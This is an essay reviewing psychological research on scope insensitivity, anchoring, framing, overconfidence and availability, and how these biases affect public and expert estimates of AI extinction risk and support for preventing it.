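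Answers that barely change with scale can mean that people overvalue the small benefit. If 100 million households each paid $80 to save 2,000 birds, the total would be $8 billion, or $4 million a bird. At $88 a household for 200,000 birds, they would pay $44,000 a bird. People more plausibly offered too much for 2,000 birds than too little for 200,000. Similarly, a public that would pay as much to prevent a minor AI accident as to prevent a catastrophe might be overspending on the accident.

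### Images and moral satisfaction

Kahneman and his colleagues explained the flat answers by what they called valuation by prototype. A reader of the bird question pictures one exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and the feeling this evokes determines how much the reader offers to pay. The number of birds adds a little to that feeling but does not multiply it. This is close to the affect heuristic, in which people judge by an overall good or bad feeling.

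Another explanation, from Kahneman and Jack Knetsch, is the purchase of moral satisfaction. On this view people pay for the warm glow of supporting a good cause, and how much glow they want depends on them and not on the birds. Kahneman and Knetsch tested this with three groups of 66 to 78 people. Each group said how much it would pay for a public service, and the first two groups then said how much of that money should go to narrower services within it. These were the average amounts:

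| | First asked about environmental services | First asked about disaster preparedness | First asked about rescue equipment and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $136 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and staff | $14 | $75 | $123 |

On average, people offered between $123 and $152 for whichever service the researchers mentioned first, as one would expect if they were buying satisfaction. But Carson pointed out that the first group had little reason to think that environmental services included disaster preparedness. He also thought it normal to pay less for something after committing money to other things. The median offers for the first service mentioned were $50, $50 and $25, so the typical person offered less for the narrowest service.

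Why people would pay matters more to someone raising money to prevent an AI catastrophe than to economists, who generally care only whether they really would. If donors want moral satisfaction, they can get it from any charity, and Yudkowsky suggested that this might be why so few people supported work on existential risks. If they are responding to an image, extinction is at a disadvantage because it is hard to picture. The Norwegian data support the role of satisfaction a little. When Lopes and Kipperberg allowed for people who said they would pay for any good environmental cause, or who named their usual charitable amount, the elasticity rose from 0.27 to 0.38.

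### Experiments on human lives

For human lives, a flat response is harder to justify by falling marginal value. Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope Insensitivity*, describe possible attitudes with one formula:

response = X × Nᵇ

Here X is the response to one person in danger, N is the number of people in danger, and b is the scope elasticity. If every life counts equally, b is 1. If b is between 0 and 1, each additional life counts for less than the one before, which psychologists call psychophysical numbing. If b is negative, people respond less to many victims than to one. Dickert and colleagues suggest that b should exceed 1 when enough people are in danger to threaten the survival of the whole group.

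The experiments don't show a stable value of b. In an influential 1997 paper, David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked people about saving 4,500 refugees. Participants thought this did more good in a camp of 11,000 than in one of 250,000, apparently because it was a larger share of the camp. This differs from the effect in the bird survey, since the number of lives saved was the same in both camps.

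Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the paper's experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. They replicated the second experiment twice. The refugee experiment, the paper's best known, failed to replicate all three times, and each time people preferred saving the smaller share. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* lists the outcome as mixed, a label that doesn't show how consistently the refugee result reversed.

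Another widely cited paper, Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* (2004), argued that quantity matters less when people judge by feeling than when they calculate. In one experiment, the monetary value of a gift mattered less when the gift was music books, which arouse some feeling, than when it was cash. Feldman and a colleague repeated this experiment and found the predicted difference, but it accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in answers, compared with 2 per cent in the original. FORRT lists this replication as mixed too.

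The evidence is weakest for the identifiable victim effect, the idea that people give more to one person with a name and a face than to anonymous victims. In 2005 Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported that identifying sick children increased what people would give to one child, but not to a group of eight. In a replication, 1,835 Americans were asked to imagine giving part of a $5 payment, and neither the number of children nor their names and photographs made a detectable difference. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying victims and helping them. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected it for publication bias in 2023, the correlation fell to 0.002. The claim that AI risk gets little money because it has no identifiable victim therefore relies on an effect that may not exist.

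*University of Sussex neuroscientists reveal limits of human compassion for global crises* (Harris, 2026) describes how researchers looked for numbing in the brain by scanning British volunteers while they read 200 headlines about real threats to between one person and tens of thousands. The volunteers also had entries in a cash prize draw and sometimes learned that they might lose up to 1,000 of them. Brain activity increased with the number of entries at risk but broadly decreased with the number of lives at risk. When the people at risk were abroad, activity was very low for a single life, higher for middling numbers and low again for the largest.

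This result fits a negative value of b better than the bird survey does, but it concerns brain activity rather than decisions about how much to spend. The headlines described real events, so those about thousands of people probably differed from those about one person in other ways besides the number of people. The volunteers' comments suggested that they paid more attention to events at home because such events were more likely to affect them or people they knew. An AI catastrophe that threatened everyone would also threaten them and the people they knew.

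### Forecasts over three and six months

Questions about probability avoid the argument over what people ought to value. In early 2012 Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who were running a large forecasting tournament, asked some forecasters how likely the Syrian government was to fall within three months and asked others how likely it was to fall within six.

| Average forecast | Within three months | Within six months |
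|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 40% | 41% |
| Superforecasters (those with the best records) | 15% | 24% |

If the danger to the government were constant, a 40 per cent chance over three months would imply a 64 per cent chance over six, because 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The superforecasters' 15 per cent over three months would imply about 28 per cent over six, close to the 24 per cent they gave. Kahneman had predicted that people would ignore the time limit, and the superforecasters' answers surprised him.

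The Syrian question was an extreme case. On other questions, ordinary forecasters took too little account of the time limit but did not ignore it. The problem could still distort surveys about AI, since people asked about the chance of catastrophe within 10 years may give much the same answer as people asked about the chance within 50 years. Researchers could check for this by giving different time limits to different groups.

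### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

Yudkowsky suggested that the idea of extinction sets off a "different mode of thinking", in which people who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, in which 78 per cent said human extinction would be bad.

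The main experiment by Schubert and colleagues used a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit. People compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those who did then judged whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 per cent and everyone dying. Parfit thought the second difference was greater, because only extinction also destroys the future. The researchers counted people who agreed with him as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

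| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People whose top cause was existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| About zebras instead of humans | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | | |
| With a reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | | |
| Survivors eventually reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

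Schubert and colleagues concluded that people concentrate on the immediate deaths and overlook the future unless reminded of it. The zebra and sterility results fit this, since both versions make the victims' deaths less prominent, although the sterility result fell just short of statistical significance in the American sample. The effect of the reminder is harder to interpret because it was an instruction in bold type to consider the long-term consequences, and some participants may have taken it as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

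The majority's answer to the plain question is not scope insensitivity. In a world of 8 billion people, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion, so anyone who counts deaths carefully should say that the first is greater. Under Dickert's formula, the second would be greater only if b were above about 3.1. People who give Parfit's answer do so because they also count the lives that extinction would prevent, not because they are better at counting deaths.

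Whether to count those lives is a moral question. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated humanity's potential at 10¹⁶ future lives or more. By that estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. But many philosophers doubt that failing to create a happy person harms anyone. When Schubert and colleagues asked whether creating a happy person makes the world better, the average answer was 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to undecided. Psychologists can show that people forgot about the future, but they can't show that people who thought about it were wrong to give it little weight.

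### How high a priority people give it

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked how preventing extinction compares with other goals. They ran five studies between July 2022 and March 2024, so opinions may have changed since. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

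The priority people gave to preventing extinction depended on how the researchers asked. Asked about extinction alone, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another group ranked eight goals, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. Seeing options side by side usually makes people more sensitive to scope, but here it led them to give preventing extinction a lower priority.

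The median American surveyed said that the chance of extinction would have to be about 30 per cent before preventing it became the highest priority. Coleman and colleagues tried to lower this threshold by first asking about 500 people the same question about the death of a whole city of one million. Afterwards, their median threshold for extinction was 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent among people who had not considered the city. But the two groups gave preventing extinction almost the same priority over healthcare, education and other goals.

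In another experiment, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. This didn't change their priorities either, but it reduced their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 per cent. If people ranked extinction low only because they had failed to multiply, at least one of these lessons should have raised its ranking. They may instead have fixed views about what government is for, or doubt that spending to prevent extinction would achieve much, but Coleman and colleagues could not tell which.

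The same research contains evidence against the claim that people want to spend too little. In Coleman's survey, the median American thought the world was spending 2 per cent of its income on reducing the risk of extinction and should spend 11 per cent, or more than $10 trillion a year. But it would be inconsistent to take this figure literally while dismissing $80 for 2,000 birds as meaningless. Few respondents can have worked out what 11 per cent of the world's income would buy, and Boyle cites a review of 28 studies in which people's hypothetical payments exceeded their real ones by a median of 35 per cent.

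### Removing the psychology

The case for taking the number of deaths into account doesn't depend on experiments. Suppose the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people this century is 5 per cent, and a $1 trillion programme would reduce it to 4 per cent. The programme would save 80 million lives on average, at $12,500 each, without counting any future generations. Someone who accepts those figures and thinks every life matters equally has a strong reason to support it, even if the bird survey had found no scope insensitivity. A sceptic can dispute the 5 per cent or doubt that the programme would work. A few philosophers reject adding lives together at all. John Taurek argued that if you can save either one person or fifty, you should toss a coin, so that each person has the same chance.

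The prediction that the public will spend too little does depend on psychology, at least as AI writers usually make it. It assumes that the low elasticities found in surveys about birds and water also apply to votes and budgets, which is uncertain, and that people's support for preventing smaller disasters is about right, which is mostly untested.

Economic incentives are another reason to expect too little spending. If the United States paid for the $1 trillion programme alone, only about 4 per cent of the people protected would be Americans. Counting only American lives, the cost would be about $310,000 per life saved instead of $12,500. Every other country would have a similar reason to wait for someone else to pay, even if its citizens understood the numbers perfectly. In that case, better public understanding of large numbers would not be enough, and countries would need an agreement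 to share the cost.

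## Anchoring, framing and overconfidence in probabilities of AI catastrophe

Cutting the risk of extinction from 5 per cent to 4 is worth a great deal only if 5 per cent was roughly right. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, so figures like this come from asking people. Their answers can shift with a number they have just seen (anchoring) or with the wording and format of the question (framing). People also tend to be surer of their answers than their accuracy justifies (overconfidence).

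### The wheel of fortune

Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated anchoring by spinning a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of people. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than the number the wheel landed on, then asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 per cent among those who saw it stop at 65.

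Many Labs 1 tested anchoring with four other questions. For example, the researchers told some people that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York and others that it is less than 6,000 miles away, then asked everyone for the distance. All four questions produced differences of more than one standard deviation, which is rare in psychology and larger than in the original study. When the difference is one standard deviation, a randomly chosen person who saw the high number gives a higher answer than a randomly chosen person who saw the low number about 76% of the time.

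However, both statements about New York were true, and someone with no idea of the distance could reasonably treat them as hints. A number from a wheel gives no hint, so it is a stricter test of whether anchoring is an error. The evidence from obviously random numbers is less consistent, and *Anchoring (cognitive bias)*, an online reference article, mentions a study using die rolls that did not find the effect. The numbers people see before estimating the risk from AI, such as other people's published estimates and the examples in a questionnaire, are more like the distances than the wheel because they look as if they might be relevant.

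### Why anchors work

Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the anchor, adjust towards a more sensible answer and stop too soon. If so, people should move further from the anchor when they enjoy thinking hard, are not distracted or know about the bias beforehand. In 2024 Lukas Röseler's group repeated influential experiments with 657 people and tested all three predictions. The group found anchoring again, but none of the three factors made a detectable difference.

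*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, however, reports an experiment with 1,968 people in which distracting them did increase anchoring, as did using more extreme anchors. *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022) pools the estimates from 96 studies, so researchers can look for such patterns in earlier work too. Another explanation of anchoring is that asking whether 65 per cent is too high brings to mind facts that would fit a high figure. An argument that survey answers depend on the numbers in the question doesn't require either explanation, but the choice of remedy may depend on which is right. If adjusting too little isn't what causes anchoring, urging people to adjust more may not help.

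One of the studies that Yudkowsky cited for anchoring has lost credibility. Brian Wansink, Robert Kent and Stephen Hoch reported that shoppers bought about seven cans of soup when a sign limited them to 12, twice as many as when there was no limit. Their paper, *An Anchoring and Adjustment Model of Purchase Quantity Decisions*, describes two field experiments and two laboratory experiments. The University of Illinois press release *Supermarket Displays that Doubled Sales* (1998) describes tests of such signs on 21 products in 89 shops. Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper* (2018) discusses a BuzzFeed investigation into how Wansink had manipulated data to get results the media would like.

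Journals have retracted more than a dozen of Wansink's papers, though apparently not his soup study. Even if its data are sound, shoppers may take a purchase limit as a sign that the price is unusually good, which is a sensible reason to buy more. The study is no longer good evidence that anchoring affects everyday decisions, but Many Labs 1 is much stronger evidence that anchoring exists.

### Ranges that are too narrow

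Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa studied overconfidence by asking business students to estimate quantities such as American egg production. For each quantity, students gave a range that was meant to have a 98 per cent chance of containing the true value. About 2 per cent of the true values should have fallen outside the ranges, but 42.6 per cent did.

Asking for more certainty barely helped. A group who gave ranges they were 99.9 per cent sure of still missed the right answer 40 per cent of the time. Training worked better. Another group's miss rate fell from 34 to 19 per cent after the researchers showed them their results and explained the problem at length, but this was still far above the 2 per cent target.

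Critics have objected that quiz questions are often chosen because they are deceptive. Most people think Rome is further south than New York, and a quiz-writer might choose that question because Rome is actually further north. In 1991 Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting asked participants which of two randomly chosen German cities had more inhabitants. Participants were right 72 per cent of the time and on average 71 per cent sure. On ordinary quiz questions the same participants were right 53 per cent of the time and on average 67 per cent sure.

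Choosing questions at random does not always remove overconfidence. When Dale Griffin and Tversky asked which of two randomly chosen American states had the higher school graduation rate, people were right about half the time but were 66 per cent sure on average. Deceptive questions also explain Alpert and Raiffa's result less well, because a student who knew nothing about eggs could have given an enormous range.

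A stronger objection concerns the format. Peter Juslin and his colleagues found that people are much less overconfident when the researcher supplies a range and asks how likely it is to contain the answer. They suggested that people who have to produce a range think of a few similar cases and report how widely those vary. This would give ranges that are too narrow even if the cases were a fair sample. Suppose someone recalls n cases at random and gives a range from the lowest to the highest. The true value is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the order, and it falls outside the range if it comes first or last:

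chance of a miss = 2 ÷ (n + 1)

Someone who remembers four cases will miss 40 per cent of the time, close to Alpert and Raiffa's figure, and would need to remember 99 cases to miss only 2 per cent of the time. People probably don't follow this rule exactly, but it shows how they could be badly overconfident without any wish to seem clever.

Professionals give overconfident forecasts too. In 2024 Sandy Campbell and Don Moore published an analysis of a long-running survey of American economic forecasters, who were 53 per cent confident on average but right only 23 per cent of the time. The forecasts were in the economists' own field, so their overconfidence was not a product of trivia questions chosen to mislead them.

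A survey of AI researchers can reduce overconfidence by asking separately for an early date, a late date and a middle one. In experiments published in 2004, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found that separate questions produced better ranges than a single request for a range. There is weaker evidence for asking about the extreme dates first, which assumes that people adjust too little from their own best guess.

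Overconfidence is a reason to widen a forecast in both directions. A researcher who is 90 per cent sure that AI will be able to do her job between 2030 and 2036 should allow for both earlier and later dates. But overconfidence is not a reason to raise a 2 per cent chance of extinction to 42.6 per cent. Alpert and Raiffa's 2 per cent was the probability left outside a range for a quantity that certainly had some value, while an estimate of extinction concerns a single event that may never happen.

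### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most detailed estimates of extinction risk come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to a post by the institute and Bridget Williams, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made private forecasts, then debated them online, with prizes for useful arguments. The institute also surveyed college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. The table gives the median estimates.

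| Group | Extinction from AI by 2100 | The same, as chances in a million | Extinction from any cause by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3% | 30,000 | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 3,800 | 1% |
| Public, asked for a percentage | 2% | 20,000 | 5% |
| Public, asked for "1 in X" after seeing examples | 1 in 30 million | 0.03 | 1 in 15 million |

The last two rows come from the same survey sample. The institute first asked 912 graduates to estimate the risks as percentages. In a follow-up survey, it showed participants ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million), then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. Their median estimate for extinction by AI fell by a factor of 600,000.

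The follow-up changed two things at once, so it doesn't show whether the examples or the "1 in X" format made the difference. The examples could have acted as anchors. The format may also have suggested small numbers, because people mostly see such odds in reports of lotteries and rare accidents. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking half the participants for percentages and half for odds, and showing the examples to half of each group.

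Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a further test in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the researchers removed the lowest of the examples, several people chose the lowest one that remained. They may have meant that extinction by AI was extremely unlikely, without having a particular number in mind.

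The percentages may not be literal either. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the American competition regulator, described herself as an optimist about AI. When asked whether the chance of extinction was zero, she said, in Karger's paraphrase, that it was maybe 15 per cent. Someone who really believed that would expect more than a billion deaths on average, which is hard to reconcile with optimism.

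The lower answers are not necessarily correct. A 1-in-15-million chance of extinction over 78 years is hard to believe as a literal estimate. If that risk stayed constant, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, while mammal species typically last about a million. Humans are more widespread and resourceful than most mammals, but they have also built nuclear weapons.

### Whether experts change their answers too

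Nobody seems to have tested whether the same change of format would lower the estimates of experts and superforecasters. Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not yet done so. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, a post about plans for further tournaments, lists better ways to elicit low probabilities among the topics to study.

People who forecast often, or who already had an opinion about AI, would probably change their answers less. But even a much smaller change than the public's could lead to very different conclusions. If the experts' estimate of 3 per cent fell by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, it would be about 1 in 33,000.

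Experts don't agree on what a small probability is. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The median of such answers doesn't show these disagreements, which are far larger than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

 

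Format is unlikely to explain all of this disagreement. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.1 per cent. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject and, in Karger's view, came to understand each other's arguments, but the two groups hardly moved closer together. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans at almost all economically important mental work by 2100.

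Their answers were much closer when the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider set of disasters, including the death of half of humanity. The worried group put the chance at 40 per cent and the sceptics at 30 per cent. The higher figures do not reflect a framing bias, since a longer period and a broader outcome should both raise the probability. Quoting only the 0.1 per cent leaves out the serious danger that the sceptics expected later.

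Forecasting records don't yet show whether to believe experts or superforecasters about AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It had not published the 2024 results by October 2025, so the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers remains the main source for wording effects. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Asked instead when machines could fully automate every occupation, they gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

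Those dates are 69 years apart, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Only the first told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the second began by asking about particular occupations. Thinking about surgeons or lorry drivers may have reminded them of obstacles they would otherwise have overlooked.

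The first date moved 13 years earlier in one year, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports this shift and also warns about framing effects. The shift is reasonable evidence of growing expectations, because the question stayed the same. But anyone who cites 2047 as the date researchers expect has to explain why 2116 is wrong.

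The survey also put one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to each researcher.

| Cause and period | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |

The second question describes one way the first could come true, so it should not have a higher probability. The researchers' answers resemble those of the analysts in Istanbul, who gave a higher probability to the more specific story. Mentioning a loss of control may have made catastrophe easier to imagine.

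AI Impacts' *FAQ* nevertheless describes the result as robust, because every version of the question had a median of at least 5 per cent. It also addresses the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to take part, reporting that the median was still 5 per cent among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that the figure doesn't come from a few committed campaigners. But every version asked for a percentage, so the results don't show how researchers would answer if asked for odds.

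AI Impacts doubts that the format matters as much for its respondents. It argues that someone who believed the risk was one in a million would enter 0 or 1 per cent, not 5, and that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers. Both arguments are reasonable, but the public in the tournament also gave medians of 2 and 5 per cent before giving far smaller odds, and people who think a risk is negligible have less reason to think about it. AI Impacts is right that researchers have observed the effect only once, which is a reason to repeat the experiment with AI researchers.

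Who is asked can matter as much as how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes how an audience at Harvard answered a question adapted from the survey. Their median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent band, compared with 5 per cent among researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the subject, the question had an added phrase, and people picked from bands instead of writing a number, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

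### Better questions and clearer reports

Researchers can test an elicitation method on rare events whose frequency they know. During the podcast, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger gave as correct. One person's answer is little evidence, but an experiment with many such questions could show whether examples make answers more accurate or just move them closer to the example figures. A method that works for bee stings still might not work for extinction, which has no record of past cases.

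A survey about AI should therefore assign formats and time limits to people at random and publish all the results. It can also ask people to estimate risks under stated conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey from May and June 2026 that asked forecasters to consider particular scenarios of AI progress. Such questions help separate people who expect slow progress from people who expect fast progress to be safe.

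*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends giving a probability in several formats and avoiding comparisons between "1 in X" figures, because some readers mistake a larger X for a larger risk. The "chances in a million" column in the tournament table avoids this problem.

Reports also need to state accurately what forecasters were asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel of experts predicted what share of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. The average prediction was 23 per cent, which the institute at first presented as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. It later corrected the wording, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. A panellist could be certain that progress would be slow and still predict that 23 per cent of colleagues would call it rapid.

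Survey forecasts of dates need the same care. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must fit a curve to each researcher's few answers and then decide how to combine the curves. He recommends reporting a range instead of a single median year. In his reanalysis, the range is 2048 to 2103.

Very small estimates need an extra check. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound:

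chance of disaster = (chance if the argument is sound × chance it is sound) + (chance if it is flawed × chance it is flawed)

Suppose an argument implies that the risk from AI is 1 in 30 million, but it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 per cent if it were. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, some 300 times higher than the argument implies. The same calculation lowers very high estimates. If an argument for a 95 per cent risk has a 40 per cent chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5 per cent if it were, the overall risk is 59 per cent.

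### Arguments that rely on a median

The margin of error around a survey median doesn't include errors caused by how the question was asked. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts in an economic model, reports a range of 0.55 to 1.23 per cent around the superforecasters' 1 per cent estimate of extinction risk. That range reflects variation among the forecasters, but not how their answers might have differed in another format.

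This matters most when someone multiplies the median by something large. Suppose a $1 trillion programme would remove a fifth of the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people. If the risk is 2 per cent, the programme saves 32 million lives on average, at about $31,000 each. If the risk is 1 in 30 million, it saves about 53 lives, at about $19 billion each. Both estimates of the risk came from the same survey sample, so a campaigner who cites the first and a sceptic who cites the second are both treating a questionnaire answer as a measurement. Carlsmith's estimate, which multiplies several probabilities, has a similar weakness because those probabilities are one person's judgements.

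Arguments that need less precise probabilities still hold. The surveys are enough to refute the claim that no serious AI researcher worries about extinction, whatever the respondents meant by 5 per cent. A government deciding whether to fund AI safety research may need to know only that the risk is not negligible, but it needs reasons for thinking so that don't depend on how a survey question was asked.

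## Availability, affect and the bystander effect as explanations of inaction

Few people who give AI a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity do anything about it. In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky suggested that availability, the affect heuristic and the bystander effect were among the reasons. Most of the experiments behind these ideas have held up fairly well, but the theories meant to explain their results have weaker support.

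### Letters and the ease of recall

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) tested whether people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people whether each of the consonants K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people judged most of them more common in first place. The median estimate for each letter was that it came first twice as often as third. Their explanation was that words beginning with K, such as "kitchen", are easier to think of than words with K in third place, such as "bake".

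Many Labs 3, a multi-laboratory project, replicated the result in 2016 with about 2,900 people, according to FORRT's *Availability*. The average answer leaned towards the first position by half a standard deviation. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 69 per cent of people leaned that way, the same share as in 1973.

It is less clear that ease of recall causes the error. Tversky and Kahneman chose their five letters from the eight consonants that are more common as the third letter of a word than as the first. The other 12 consonants are more common as the first. Someone who knew only that most consonants are more common as the first letter would get all five wrong without trying to recall any words.

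Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, tested a wider range of letters in German, comparing first position with second. They began by measuring availability directly. They gave 131 students ten seconds at a time to write down words with a given letter in one position or the other, and timed 20 more as they thought of single words. For nearly every letter, words were easier to recall when the letter came first, so people relying on availability should have judged nearly every letter more common in first position.

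The 581 students who then judged the letters did not do this. Their answers generally followed the real frequencies, although they were too close to an even split. Sedlmeier and colleagues had predicted this pattern from earlier research on letters:

judged share in first place = 50 + 0.3 × (real share − 50)

The letter G, for example, comes first in 99 per cent of the German words that have it in first or second place, and the formula predicts that people will estimate about 65 per cent. For C, the real share is 10 per cent and the predicted estimate is 38 per cent.

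This was not a direct replication, because the language and the letter positions were different, but both studies included L, N and R. Most of the Americans wrongly thought these letters were more common in first position, while the German students who judged only one letter tended to favour second position, which was correct. People therefore seem to have a rough sense of how common things are, but it fails on some questions.

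Another line of research tries to separate how easily examples come to mind from how many do. The LessWrong post *Availability heuristic considered ambiguous* describes a 1995 study by Michaela Wänke and colleagues, who had people write ten words with T as the third letter and ten beginning with T. People still thought that words beginning with T were much more common, which may be because that list felt easier to write or because they already believed it.

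In the best-known experiment on ease of retrieval, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues (1991) asked people to recall either a few or many occasions on which they had been assertive. Those asked for many rated themselves less assertive, apparently because the examples were hard to find. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) contrasts a meta-analysis, which put such effects at about 0.4 standard deviations after correcting for publication bias, with two failures to replicate the original experiment. One used a large national sample and the other followed a plan fixed in advance. The idea that people feel safer because they find it hard to recall a catastrophe therefore has weak support.

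### Causes of death and the role of the news

Availability can affect how people judge danger. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, which Yudkowsky's chapter recounts, people thought that accidents killed about as many Americans as disease, though disease killed about 16 times as many. They also thought that murder was more common than suicide, though suicide was about twice as common. The usual explanation is that newspapers report murders and accidents more than strokes.

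Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005) compared several explanations for judgements of this kind, and two fitted best, almost equally well. One was that people think of deaths among their own family, friends and acquaintances. The other was the pattern from the letter study, in which people roughly know the real frequencies but shift their estimates towards the average. That shift alone can make people seem to exaggerate dramatic dangers, because many of them, such as tornadoes, are rare. It cannot explain why people judge murder to be more common than suicide, since it leaves the order unchanged.

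If people rely mostly on what has happened to those they know, news coverage and films matter less than either side of the AI debate tends to assume. Findings about how people judge causes of death are also weaker evidence about how they judge extinction. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments all concerned frequencies, or probabilities that reduce easily to frequencies. They discussed unique events but did not test them. A person can recall more murders than suicides, but nobody can recall a human extinction, so availability would have to affect judgments of extinction risk through how easily people can imagine the event.

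Films should make an AI takeover easier to imagine, which is why sceptics blame them for fear of AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) worry instead that killer robots and charismatic heroes lead audiences to think of a takeover as fiction, like superhero villains. Research on how people judge the frequency of letters and causes of death does not settle which effect is larger, but an experimenter could test this by showing a film clip to half of a group and asking everyone how probable a takeover is.

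### Risks and benefits on one scale

The affect heuristic implies that people judge a technology's risks and benefits by one overall feeling, so information about its risks should also change their opinion of its benefits, and vice versa. Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested this in 2000. Participants rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives for risk and benefit, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each text covered only risks or only benefits, and made them seem either high or low. In one low-benefit text, for example, participants read that natural gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or refrigeration.

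*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 Americans and Britons. The table shows changes, on a 10-point scale, in the rating that the text did not mention.

| Content of the text | Rating not mentioned | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks are high | Benefits | Down | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefits | Up | +0.74 |
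| Benefits are high | Risks | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risks | Up | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions came true. The correlation between changes in the two ratings was −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one, compared with −0.74 in the original. The link is weaker for any one person than these figures suggest, because each was calculated from 12 summary results, one for each combination of technology and text. Averaging had already removed most of the variation between people.

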